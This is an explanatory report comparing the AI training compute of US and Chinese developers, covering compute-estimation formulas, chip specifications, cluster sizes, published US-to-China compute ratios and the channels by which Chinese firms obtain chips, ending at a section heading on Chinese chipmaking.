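# The Training-Compute Gap Between Chinese and US AI Developers, and How Much Chips Matter for Capability

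## What it means to compare 10,000 A100s with 100,000 H100s

Companies make modern AI models by running a great deal of arithmetic on specialised chips. US developers can use several times to tens of times as much computing power as Chinese developers, and since October 2022 US export controls have limited which chips Chinese companies may buy. The best Chinese models still trail the best American ones by only months. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many commentators took it as proof that a company could do without huge numbers of advanced chips. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, rejected that conclusion but accepted that the early controls had been flawed.

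Either view needs some measure of the gap. A simple one compares a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which DeepSeek's parent company built in 2021, with the clusters of about 100,000 Nvidia H100s that two American companies reported in 2024. The calculation is only multiplication, but it depends on several terms that need explaining.

### Chips, clusters and training compute

The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed them to draw computer graphics, which mostly means doing the same simple calculation on many pieces of data at once. Most of the work in an AI model is multiplying large grids of numbers, which is the same kind of task. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason GPUs suit AI better than the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. The paper also reports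 that Nvidia, the American company that designs all the chips discussed here, accounts for over 90% of data-centre GPU sales.

Computing work is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second, written FLOP/s. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a model. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI training, estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A single A100 running at its full rated speed would need more than 2,000 years to do that many operations.

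Developers therefore split the job among the chips of a cluster, which is thousands of chips joined by a fast network. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, processes a different batch of text, and computes its own corrections to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it behaves. The cluster has to combine these corrections before the next step can begin. Large models also do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide the model among several chips, which must then exchange intermediate results during each step. Ten thousand chips scattered among a hundred data centres with slow links are of little use for training one large model, although they work well for answering users' questions.

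Chips that train a model together lose some speed to coordination. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi et al., 2024), DeepSeek's own account of the A100 cluster, reports training times for a small language model on different numbers of chips. Going from 40 chips to 640, a 16-fold increase, cut the time per training step from 79.6 seconds to 6.5. That made training about 12 times faster, or about three-quarters of the ideal speed. Breakdowns also slow training, since a run can last for months and some hardware will fail along the way. DeepSeek's system typically saves its progress every five minutes, so a failure loses only the last few minutes of work.

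Developers use their chips mainly for pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and inference. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. In RL, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model according to the scores. Inference is running a trained model to produce answers. RL also includes inference, because the model has to generate a great many attempts for the grader to score. This overlap matters most for reasoning models, which developers train largely by RL to work through a problem at length before answering.

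### Two ways to estimate training compute

Some developers publish the training compute of their models, but many do not, and outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of models, describes two main ways. One counts the operations from the size of the model and its data:

**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections afterwards takes about four more operations. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens of text.

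The formula counts only "active" parameters because, in a design called mixture of experts, each token passes through only a few parts of the model. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, has 671 billion parameters, but *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) estimates that each token effectively uses about 38 billion. With the 14.8 trillion training tokens that DeepSeek reported, the formula gives a little over 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6 × 10^25, about 18 times as much. Press also counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while Epoch AI counts them as two, so their figures for the same training run can differ by a factor of two.

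The other method starts from the hardware:

**training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilization × training time**

Utilization is the share of the chips' maximum speed that a training run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, and Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, who set out both formulas in 2022, suggested 30% for language models where the true figure is unknown. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor consulting firm, describes GPT-4's training run as about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP on roughly 20,000 A100s over 90 to 100 days, which implies utilization of about 40–44%. The term can mislead because it is also used for the share of chips that scheduling software keeps assigned to jobs. An and colleagues use it this way when they report 99% utilization on DeepSeek's cluster, a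 figure that does not measure how fast the chips work once a job is running.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually requires guessing utilization. That guess adds a modest error, while missing details about chips or training time add much more. Epoch AI's most confident estimates have a margin of error of a factor of three in either direction. For its most speculative estimates, the factor is about 31, which is as large as the gap between the two clusters.

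When developers disclose almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI falls back on inferring its training compute from its benchmark scores, using the relationship between scores and compute in models where it knows both. In its tests, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Because the estimates are based on benchmark scores, researchers can't use them to study whether compute raises those scores, and Epoch AI tells users of its data to exclude them from any such analysis.

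### The chips, and how to add them up

| Chip | Generation and its first year | Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s, 16-bit) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (40 GB) | Ampere, 2020 | 312 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| H100 | Hopper, 2022 | 989 | 3.35 | 1 |
| H800 | Hopper, 2022 | 989 | 3.35 | 1 |
| H20 | Hopper, 2022 | 148 | 4.0 | 0.15 |
| H200 | Hopper, 2022 | 989 | 4.8 | 1 |
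| B200 | Blackwell, 2024 | 2,250 | about 8 | 2.3 |
| B300 | Blackwell Ultra, 2025 | 2,250 | about 8 | 2.3 |

The years are when each generation began, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues; some chips came later, such as the H200 in 2024. The H100 and H200 figures match those in Alpha One Index's *AI Data Center GPU Specifications*, and the H20 figures come from Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia’s China‑Specific Cut‑Down GPUs*. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*, the B300 is no faster than the B200 at 16-bit arithmetic, but it has more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic.

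Chip speeds are easy to misquote. Halving the number of bits that represent each number usually doubles the speed, so a chip has several peak speeds, and a comparison has to use the same one throughout. BestHub, for instance, lists the H20's 16-bit speed as 296 trillion FLOP/s, which is its 8-bit speed. Suppliers also often quote a figure that assumes half the numbers in a calculation are zeros the chip can skip, which doubles the figure again and explains why Alpha One Index lists the B200 at 4,500 trillion FLOP/s. Even figures without this assumption are theoretical, because Nvidia calculates them at a clock speed that, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, a chip can hold only for a limited time before it overheats.

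Nvidia made the H800 and H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The H800 computes as fast as the H100 in the number formats that AI uses, but its links to neighbouring chips carry 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. The H20 computes much more slowly than the H100 but has slightly more memory bandwidth.

To add up a mixed collection of chips, analysts convert it to a single type. An H100-equivalent is the amount of any chip that matches the arithmetic speed of one H100, and a B300-equivalent is the same measure based on the newer B300. The 10,000 A100s come to about 3,200 H100-equivalents or 1,400 B300-equivalents, and 100,000 H100s come to about 44,000 B300-equivalents. Using arithmetic speed alone is a real weakness for inference, because a model producing an answer must repeatedly read its parameters from memory, so memory bandwidth often limits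 it more than arithmetic does. An H20 has about a seventh of an H100's arithmetic speed, but BestHub puts it up to 20% ahead of an H100 on some inference work.

### Where the two numbers come from

The 10,000 A100s belonged to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade and founded DeepSeek in 2023. An and colleagues date the cluster's construction to 2021, when large language models were not yet its main purpose. CSIS, citing the *Financial Times*, says that High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, and that only four other companies in China, all major technology firms, had as many. The A100 was then the most advanced AI chip in the world.

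The better-documented American case is Colossus, the cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's xAI uses to train its Grok models. It came online over Labor Day weekend in 2024, according to The New York Sun's *Elon Musk Says He Has Built World’s Most Powerful AI Supercomputer*. Nvidia (2024) announced on October 28 that the cluster contained 100,000 Hopper-generation chips and that xAI was already doubling its size. Kennedy's *Success Story xAI Colossus Cluster*, an account of a visit sponsored by the supplier Supermicro, identifies the chips as H100s.

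The figure for Meta's cluster rests on a statement by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who told investors on October 30, 2024, that the company was training its Llama 4 models on a cluster "bigger than 100k H100s" (*Third Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call*, 2024). He gave no exact number. State of AI's *Compute Index*, which compiles published chip counts, lists only 49,152 H100s for Meta's generative AI clusters, split equally between two clusters, based on a post by Meta's engineers. A company has an incentive to exaggerate its size on an earnings call, although a false statement to investors would also carry legal risk.

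### The arithmetic

At peak speed, the High-Flyer cluster performs 10,000 × 312 trillion, or 3.1 × 10^18, operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 H100s performs 9.9 × 10^19. The American cluster has ten times as many chips, and each chip is about 3.2 times as fast, so the cluster is about 32 times as fast.

Suppose each cluster spends 90 days training one model at 40% utilization. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the hardware formula gives:

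- 10,000 A100s: 3.12 × 10^18 × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10^6 ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP
- 100,000 H100s: 9.89 × 10^19 × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

At these rates the smaller cluster would need about 195 days to match the training compute of GPT-4. The larger one would need six.

The 32-fold ratio assumes that both clusters run equally well. If the larger cluster reached only 30% utilization, which is plausible because coordination losses grow with cluster size, while the smaller one reached 50%, the gap would shrink to 19-fold. But High-Flyer bought a cheaper version of the A100 that plugs into a standard server slot. In DeepSeek's tests, it reached 220 trillion FLOP/s on the matrix multiplications central to training, against 263 trillion for the A100s in Nvidia's own server. Allowing for that shortfall would widen the gap from 32-fold to about 38-fold. High-Flyer accepted the lower speed because,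 by DeepSeek's estimate, the whole system cost half as much as the Nvidia equivalent.

The choice of number format makes a bigger difference. H100s can train with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which A100s don't support, at twice their 16-bit speed. Training entirely in 8-bit would give 100,000 H100s a peak advantage of about 63-fold over 10,000 A100s. SemiAnalysis has published a ratio of 31.5, which is close to the figure calculated above but compares 100,000 H100s in 8-bit mode with 20,000 A100s in 16-bit mode.

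The High-Flyer cluster was also less unified than its chip count suggests. To save money on switches, its builders divided the network into two zones of roughly 600 eight-chip servers each, with a limited number of links between them. The scheduling software allowed only one job at a time to span both zones. An and colleagues say a job using every server would still run efficiently, but the language-model tests they report used at most 640 chips.

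### What the comparison leaves out

A cluster is only part of what a developer has. According to CSIS, SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025, from anonymous industry sources, that High-Flyer and DeepSeek together had at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s as well as the 10,000 A100s. Adjusted for speed, these chips equal about 28,000 H100s, nearly nine times the A100 cluster alone. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would have less than four times that computing power. That ratio is misleading too, because it compares everything one company was thought to own with a single American cluster. A fair comparison needs whole stocks on both sides, including rented chips, and developers in both countries have added many chips since early 2025.

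The size of a cluster also does not indicate how much compute went into a particular model. xAI and Meta each reported a cluster of about 100,000 H100s in the same week of October 2024. In a list from about mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok-3 and 5.2 × 10^25 for Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest of the models Meta was training. The Behemoth figure was preliminary because training had not finished, and xAI's cluster, Colossus, had grown in the meantime. Even so, the estimates differ almost ninefold between two developers that had reported clusters of similar size. On the Chinese side, the A100 cluster is a poor guide for another reason, since DeepSeek reported training V3 on H800s.

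Developers use much of their compute for experiments, failed attempts and synthetic data rather than for the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI studied R&D spending in three cases, and in each, most of the money for compute went to something other than those final runs. Chips also tend to achieve lower utilization on experiments than on final runs, so final runs account for a larger share of the operations performed than of the spending.

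The dates may distort the comparison most. High-Flyer's cluster dates from 2021 and the American ones from 2024. Epoch AI finds that, in the models it studied, the speed of each chip rose about 1.41-fold a year and the number of chips per training run about 1.69-fold. By this rough estimate, three years of growth alone would account for a 13-fold difference in computing power, even if the same company had built both clusters. Only a factor of two or three would remain for everything else. The American clusters also kept growing. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that by September 2025 the original Colossus held roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and about 30,000 Blackwell chips.

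## Estimates of how many chips each developer can use

*How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, a December 2026 paper by Konstantin Pilz and Saif Khan for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compares developers' total stocks of chips, including rented ones. It projects that at the end of 2026 the top five US developers will be able to use an average of 1.37 million B300-equivalents each, against 130,000 for the top five Chinese developers. The projected ratio is about 10 to 1, with an 80% interval of 6 to 18.

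### What the study counts

Pilz and Khan count compute access, meaning every chip a developer can use, whether owned or rented. Counting only owned chips would give very different estimates. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, and rent most of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google, DeepMind's parent company, owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. But Google also uses those chips for its other products and its cloud customers, and outsiders can only guess at DeepMind's share.

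No developer publishes a full inventory of its chips, so analysts work from indirect evidence. For OpenAI, the best evidence is the total power capacity of its data centres, which the company has disclosed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts that capacity to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. For developers that don't disclose their capacity, Epoch AI relies on financial filings, other analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. Its estimate for Anthropic, probably more than 1 million H100-equivalents, is less certain.

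These figures allow a rough check on the newer study. Pilz and Khan estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have about 1.8 million B300-equivalents at the end of 2026, or about 4.1 million H100-equivalents. That implies that OpenAI's computing capacity would grow about 2.4-fold in a year and Anthropic's up to fourfold. Both rates are plausible, since Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The Chinese figures are harder to check because some of the chips are smuggled or rented abroad, and the companies involved have little reason to disclose this.

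Pilz and Khan add up different chips by weighting each one by its speed at 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 counts as about 0.44 of a B300 at either 8-bit or 16-bit, but chips with no 8-bit mode count for less than they would in a 16-bit comparison. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* dataset also weights chips by 8-bit speed. It uses 16-bit speed for chips with no 8-bit mode, which gives them half the weight they would have in an all-16-bit comparison. This is fair if everyone else works in 8-bit, but it understates the computing power of companies with older chips if much training still happens in 16-bit.

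Comparing chips by processing speed also ignores the network, so an H800 counts as much as an H100 despite its slower links. A count of chips on one day in December also doesn't show how many a developer had while training the models it released that year. At Emberson's growth rate, a developer whose stock grew as fast as the world's had only about 55% as many B300-equivalents six months earlier, when it might have been training those models.

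Pilz and Khan argue for tighter export controls. An earlier report for the same institute by Adamson, Khan and colleagues, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, called access to large quantities of advanced chips America's main advantage over China. This stance could bias their estimates in either direction, because an advocate of tighter controls could use a large gap as evidence that existing controls work or a small one as evidence that they leak. The best protection against bias is to compare their results with estimates from people who have less at stake.

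### ByteDance and the Chinese average

One developer that is much larger than the others raises the Chinese average. Pilz and Khan project that Seed, the AI division of TikTok's creator ByteDance, will have 350,000 B300-equivalents and that DeepSeek will have 35,000.

| | B300-equivalents, end of 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1,800,000 | 4,100,000 |
| Anthropic | about 1,800,000 | 4,100,000 |
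| Average of top five US developers | 1,370,000 | 3,100,000 |
| ByteDance Seed | 350,000 | 800,000 |
| Average of top five Chinese developers | 130,000 | 300,000 |
| DeepSeek | 35,000 | 80,000 |

Five developers with an average of 130,000 have 650,000 between them. Seed accounts for more than half of that. Without it, the other four share 300,000, an average of 75,000, and the comparison with the US average becomes:

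1,370,000 ÷ 75,000 ≈ 18

Removing only the Chinese leader is a little unfair, since the American average still includes OpenAI and Anthropic. If one of those two is also removed, the remaining four US developers average about 1.26 million, and the ratio is about 17 to 1. Removing a top developer makes little difference on the American side because the top developers there are closer in size.

The average ratio is 10 to 1, but the ratio between two particular companies can be much smaller or larger. OpenAI would have about five times as much compute as Seed and about 51 times as much as DeepSeek. The average therefore overstates the compute gap for Seed by about a factor of two. It greatly understates the gap between DeepSeek and its American rivals, which matters for any argument based on DeepSeek's models.

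### Location, users and memory

Pilz and Khan also compare the two countries as a whole. They find that the US has 11 times as much compute as China if they count chips by where the data centres are, but 8.1 times as much if they count by the home country of the company using the chips. The second ratio is lower because Chinese companies rent chips in other countries. If the American total is about the same in both counts, the difference implies that Chinese companies use roughly a third as much compute abroad as China has at home.

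A government that wants to know which computers it could inspect or switch off would use the ratio that counts chips by location. The ratio that counts them by the user's nationality is more relevant to the capability of Chinese models, because a Chinese developer can train on a rented chip in Malaysia as well as on one in Beijing, as long as the rental lasts.

The American advantage shrinks further, to 6.2 to 1, when measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed. For example, the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, has about 7% of a B300's arithmetic speed but half its memory bandwidth. A hundred thousand H20s therefore equal about 6,600 B300s in arithmetic speed and 50,000 in memory bandwidth. Arithmetic speed is the better guide for pretraining, while memory bandwidth is often better for inference and much of RL.

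Even so, memory bandwidth is an incomplete measure of how well a chip runs models. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined chip sales with an index of measured inference performance and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing speed grew only 2.6-fold. New chips had evidently improved at running agents by more than their arithmetic speed suggests. Since US developers get more of the newest chips, their advantage in running agents could be larger than the 8-bit ratio, even though the bandwidth ratio suggests a smaller one. The 6.2 figure mainly suggests that the gap depends on the workload, and is only a rough estimate of the inference gap.

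### Other estimates

Most other published estimates compare national totals, and they cluster between 6 and 10 to 1. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the US 77% of total computing capacity and China 12%, a ratio of 6.4. Epoch AI published a newer analysis in October 2026, based largely on customs records, which cover most advanced AI chips because companies package nearly all of them in Taiwan. According to a Taiwanese news report on the analysis, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), the US took 72% of the AI compute acquired worldwide from 2022 onward, and China has about 10%. If both shares cover the same period, the ratio is about 7 to 1.

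China had 18% of the AI chips but only 10% of their total performance, so its average chip was about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. Comparing chip counts would therefore make the gap look much smaller than it is.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The total includes legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic chips and compute rented through the cloud. ChinaTalk compares this with an Epoch AI figure of 20 million for the leading chip designers' cumulative output, and concludes that China has access to about an eighth of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025 and calls this roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a lower total of about 2 million.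 ChinaTalk's inclusion of rented chips could explain much of the difference.

SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. That is well above Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips but within its range, which extends to 1.6 million. If SemiAnalysis's figure is right, China's total is somewhat larger, and the national ratio somewhat smaller, than Epoch AI's central estimates imply.

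Dan Wang, who writes about China's economy and technology, puts the gap at "roughly seven times" in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay of November 2026, but cites no source. His figure matches the ratio in Epoch AI's October analysis, which may be where he got it. Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought uses 9 to 1. These round figures shouldn't count as separate confirmation unless Wang and Parrack show separate data.

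| Estimate | Published | What it compares | US to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and Khan | December 2026 | Average of top five developers | about 10 |
| Pilz and Khan | December 2026 | National totals, by location | 11 |
| Pilz and Khan | December 2026 | National totals, by user's home country | 8.1 |
| RAND | May 2025 | National totals | 6.4 |
| Epoch AI, via 何 | October 2026 | Compute acquired since 2022 | about 7 |
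| Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* | October 2026 | National totals | 9 |
| Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | National totals | about 7 |

The national figures differ by less than the uncertainty in most of them. Some differences are due to dates, since Pilz and Khan project to the end of a year in which US companies were installing chips very quickly. Others are due to which chips each source covers. Taiwanese customs records cannot show chips that Chinese factories make and package at home, or whether a chip shipped to Malaysia later went to China, so Epoch AI needs other evidence for both.

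Parrack's estimate for individual companies is harder to reconcile with the others. It gives a leading US lab about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. By Pilz and Khan's figures, OpenAI has about 5 times as much as Seed, the closest Chinese developer, and most of the others are much further behind. If OpenAI has 1.8 million B300-equivalents, Parrack's ratio would give its Chinese counterpart more than 500,000, about 50% more than Pilz and Khan estimate for Seed.

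### Whether the gap has grown since 2023

The absolute gap has certainly grown. When the world's capacity more than triples each year, a steady ratio of 7 to 1 means that the difference in chips between the two countries also more than triples. It is less certain whether the ratio has grown, because nobody has published a consistent series for both countries. Epoch AI's estimates of compute used by individual developers go back to December 2023, but they cover five American developers and no Chinese ones.

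The best evidence comes from Epoch AI's October analysis, which puts the US share of newly acquired compute at 78% in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% for the whole period since 2022. If total compute grows 3.3-fold a year, about 45% of all the compute acquired by mid-2026 would have arrived in the previous six months, which implies that the US share before 2026 was about 67%. The rise from 67% to 78% is substantial, but some of it may reflect smaller shares for Europe or the Gulf states rather than China, and the analysis gives no earlier figure for China.

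Estimates from different years do not form a reliable trend. A comparison within a single dataset suggests that the American share has risen. The same news report mentions that Epoch AI had earlier put the US at about 75% of the world's frontier AI capacity at the end of 2025, but that figure and the newer 72% measure different things, so the gap between them is not evidence of a decline.

Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* has a series that is measured consistently over time, but it covers who owns compute rather than how much each developer can use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63% of global AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. These companies supply most of the compute that US developers rent, so the increase fits a widening US-China gap. It could also mean that they gained on smaller American companies.

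DeepSeek's share of the world's computing capacity appears to be falling sharply. In early 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent had about 28,000 H100-equivalents. Pilz and Khan project about 80,000 for the end of 2026, not quite three times as many, while the world's capacity would have grown about tenfold. The two estimates come from different analysts and may cover different chips, but an error large enough to erase that difference in growth seems unlikely. Overall, the evidence suggests that the national ratio has probably increased since 2023 and that DeepSeek, at least, has fallen much further behind in compute than China as a whole.

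### Concentrating chips in one project

Neither country uses all of its chips to build one model, so national totals don't determine how much compute a single developer has. Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI developers. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a tenth of the 20 million that chip designers had produced. If ChinaTalk's estimate is right, China as a whole had more compute than OpenAI at about that time, and a single Chinese project with half of the country's chips would have had 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That is close to OpenAI's total, even though China had far less compute than the US.

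CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* turns this into a policy argument. It compares compute to nuclear deterrence, where a country needs enough weapons rather than as many as its rival. According to the paper, China already has enough GPUs to match a leading US training run, based on xAI's Memphis cluster of about 100,000 GPUs, and might keep pace as US clusters grow to 300,000 or 500,000. The paper also accepts that the required number keeps rising and that one frontier model in 2030 will need millions of GPUs if current trends continue.

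Pilz and Khan's projections support the first part of this argument. Even DeepSeek's projected 35,000 B300-equivalents are about 80% as fast as 100,000 H100s. A 90-day training run using all of them, at 40% utilization and in 16-bit arithmetic, would come to about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3. Seed could do a run ten times as large. Neither would stop all its experiments and services for three months, but these figures show how a developer with a small share of the world's chips can still train a large model.

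Pooling their chips would bring Chinese developers closer to the largest American ones. The top five Chinese developers together would have 650,000 B300-equivalents at the end of 2026, and OpenAI alone would have 2.8 times as many. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, because running more experiments in parallel doesn't speed it up proportionally. That is close to the square root of the compute ratio. If the same rule holds here, the average top-five US developer would do research about 3.2 times as fast as its average Chinese counterpart, while OpenAI would be only 1.7 times as fast as a pooled Chinese project. The rule is a rough guess, but if it is approximately right, merging the Chinese developers would remove a large part of the American advantage in research speed.

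The location of the chips would also matter. China had three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026 (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's large sites, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the world (Cottier 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). Combining smaller sites for pretraining requires fast links between them, and a project that pooled everything would also have to make Nvidia and Huawei chips work together. RL is easier to spread across sites, since separate data centres can generate the attempts from which a model learns.

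A country that concentrates its chips also has fewer left for everything else. Suppose the US has nine units of compute and China has one. If China puts half of its unit into research and the US matches this, the US has 8.5 units left for running AI systems and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. This calculation, from Parrack, assumes the US needs to match China only once. If five competing American labs each spent as much as the Chinese project, the ratio would be 13 to 1. RAND similarly places China's main disadvantage outside frontier training, which used only a fraction of US companies' compute. With fewer chips, China is less able to deploy AI widely, try many research approaches and support many competing developers.

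## Trade data and documents on where Chinese developers get their chips

ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China adds up four estimates, one for each way Chinese companies get computing power. The quality of the evidence varies greatly. Sellers report legal sales in their financial filings, but nobody publishes a record of rented or smuggled chips.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
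|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' financial filings |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Chipmakers' reports |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | News reports, tender documents |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Indictments, investigative journalism |

Rented and smuggled chips make up just over half of the total. A scenario in *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from the research firm Rhodium Group, implies a similar share. The note estimates that the US compute advantage in 2027 would double from 6-fold to 12-fold if the US closed off both channels and withdrew its licences for H200 sales. For the advantage to double, those channels would have to supply about half of China's compute.

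ChinaTalk published a second estimate, by a different author, which worked backwards from the compute Chinese companies need to train and run their models. It also came to roughly 2.8 million. The two authors compared results only after finishing, but the ranges are so wide that such close agreement is partly luck.

### Legal imports

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies bought about 198,000 A100s before the first export controls in October 2022. Over the next year they bought 121,000 A800s, a version of the A100 with slower links, and 116,000 H800s. They then bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US government began requiring licences for that chip in April 2025. H20s account for about three-quarters of the legally imported chips but less than half of their computing power.

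H20s were expensive for the computing power they provided. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's spending on them at almost $18 billion, for about 220,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly $80,000 per H100-equivalent, while the H100s in the smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists cost about $25,000 each at the manufacturer's price. H20s were much better value for inference because of their high memory bandwidth.

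Legal imports were once China's main source of AI chips. According to Epoch AI, Chinese customers legally received about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, while Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, made about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. The legal trade then nearly stopped, first because the US required export licences and later because Chinese regulators blocked Nvidia's H20. In December 2025 the US government agreed to allow exports of the H200, which has almost six times the arithmetic speed of the H20.

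The newsletter The Substrate forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents of new compute in 2026. Those legally imported H200s would supply about 60% of that, or roughly 190,000 B300-equivalents, and Huawei's domestic production about a quarter. The rest would come from smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad through proxies.

The H200s arrived late and in small numbers. China had received none by April, according to Feith's testimony to a US Senate committee, *AI and the American Dream* (2026). In mid-July a senior US Commerce Department official said that deliveries had begun but were very limited, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on October 25, and announced that it would ship no more. Those sales were about 2% of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue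 for the quarter.

At $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 96,000 H200s, or about 35,000 to 42,000 B300-equivalents. That is about a fifth of The Substrate's forecast for legal imports. Any sales from the previous quarter would probably add little, because few chips had arrived by mid-July.

### Huawei's output

Huawei made about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributes to domestic production. Alibaba's chip division made about 70,000, and Cambricon, a specialist AI chip designer, made 44,000. Even these chips were only partly Chinese. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processor dies made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also manufactures Nvidia's chips, and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix.

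The Institute for Progress estimated that Huawei would produce 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the US. Feith quoted these figures to the Senate as evidence that Huawei makes only 1–2% as much computing power as the US. Epoch AI has since estimated that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s or about 390,000 B300s. That is more than twice the top of the earlier range, but less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

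Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from memory. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which manufacturers make by stacking memory dies on top of one another and placing the stack right beside the processor. Epoch AI divides Huawei's 2026 output by where the memory comes from:

| Chip | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese factories can supply |
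| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are each about half as fast as an H100, so together they equal about 53,000 B300s. That is close to the bottom of the Institute for Progress range, which the institute based on China's own capacity to make processor dies and HBM. The two studies roughly agree on how much computing power Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's figure is higher because Huawei still had foreign HBM and had designed a chip that doesn't use HBM.

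The newer figure also changes how accurate The Substrate's forecast looks. The forecast was too high for legal imports and too low for Huawei. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei's output and Nvidia's licensed sales together come to about 430,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, which is more than the forecast for all sources combined but within its interval of 150,000 to 600,000.

### What limits Chinese chipmaking

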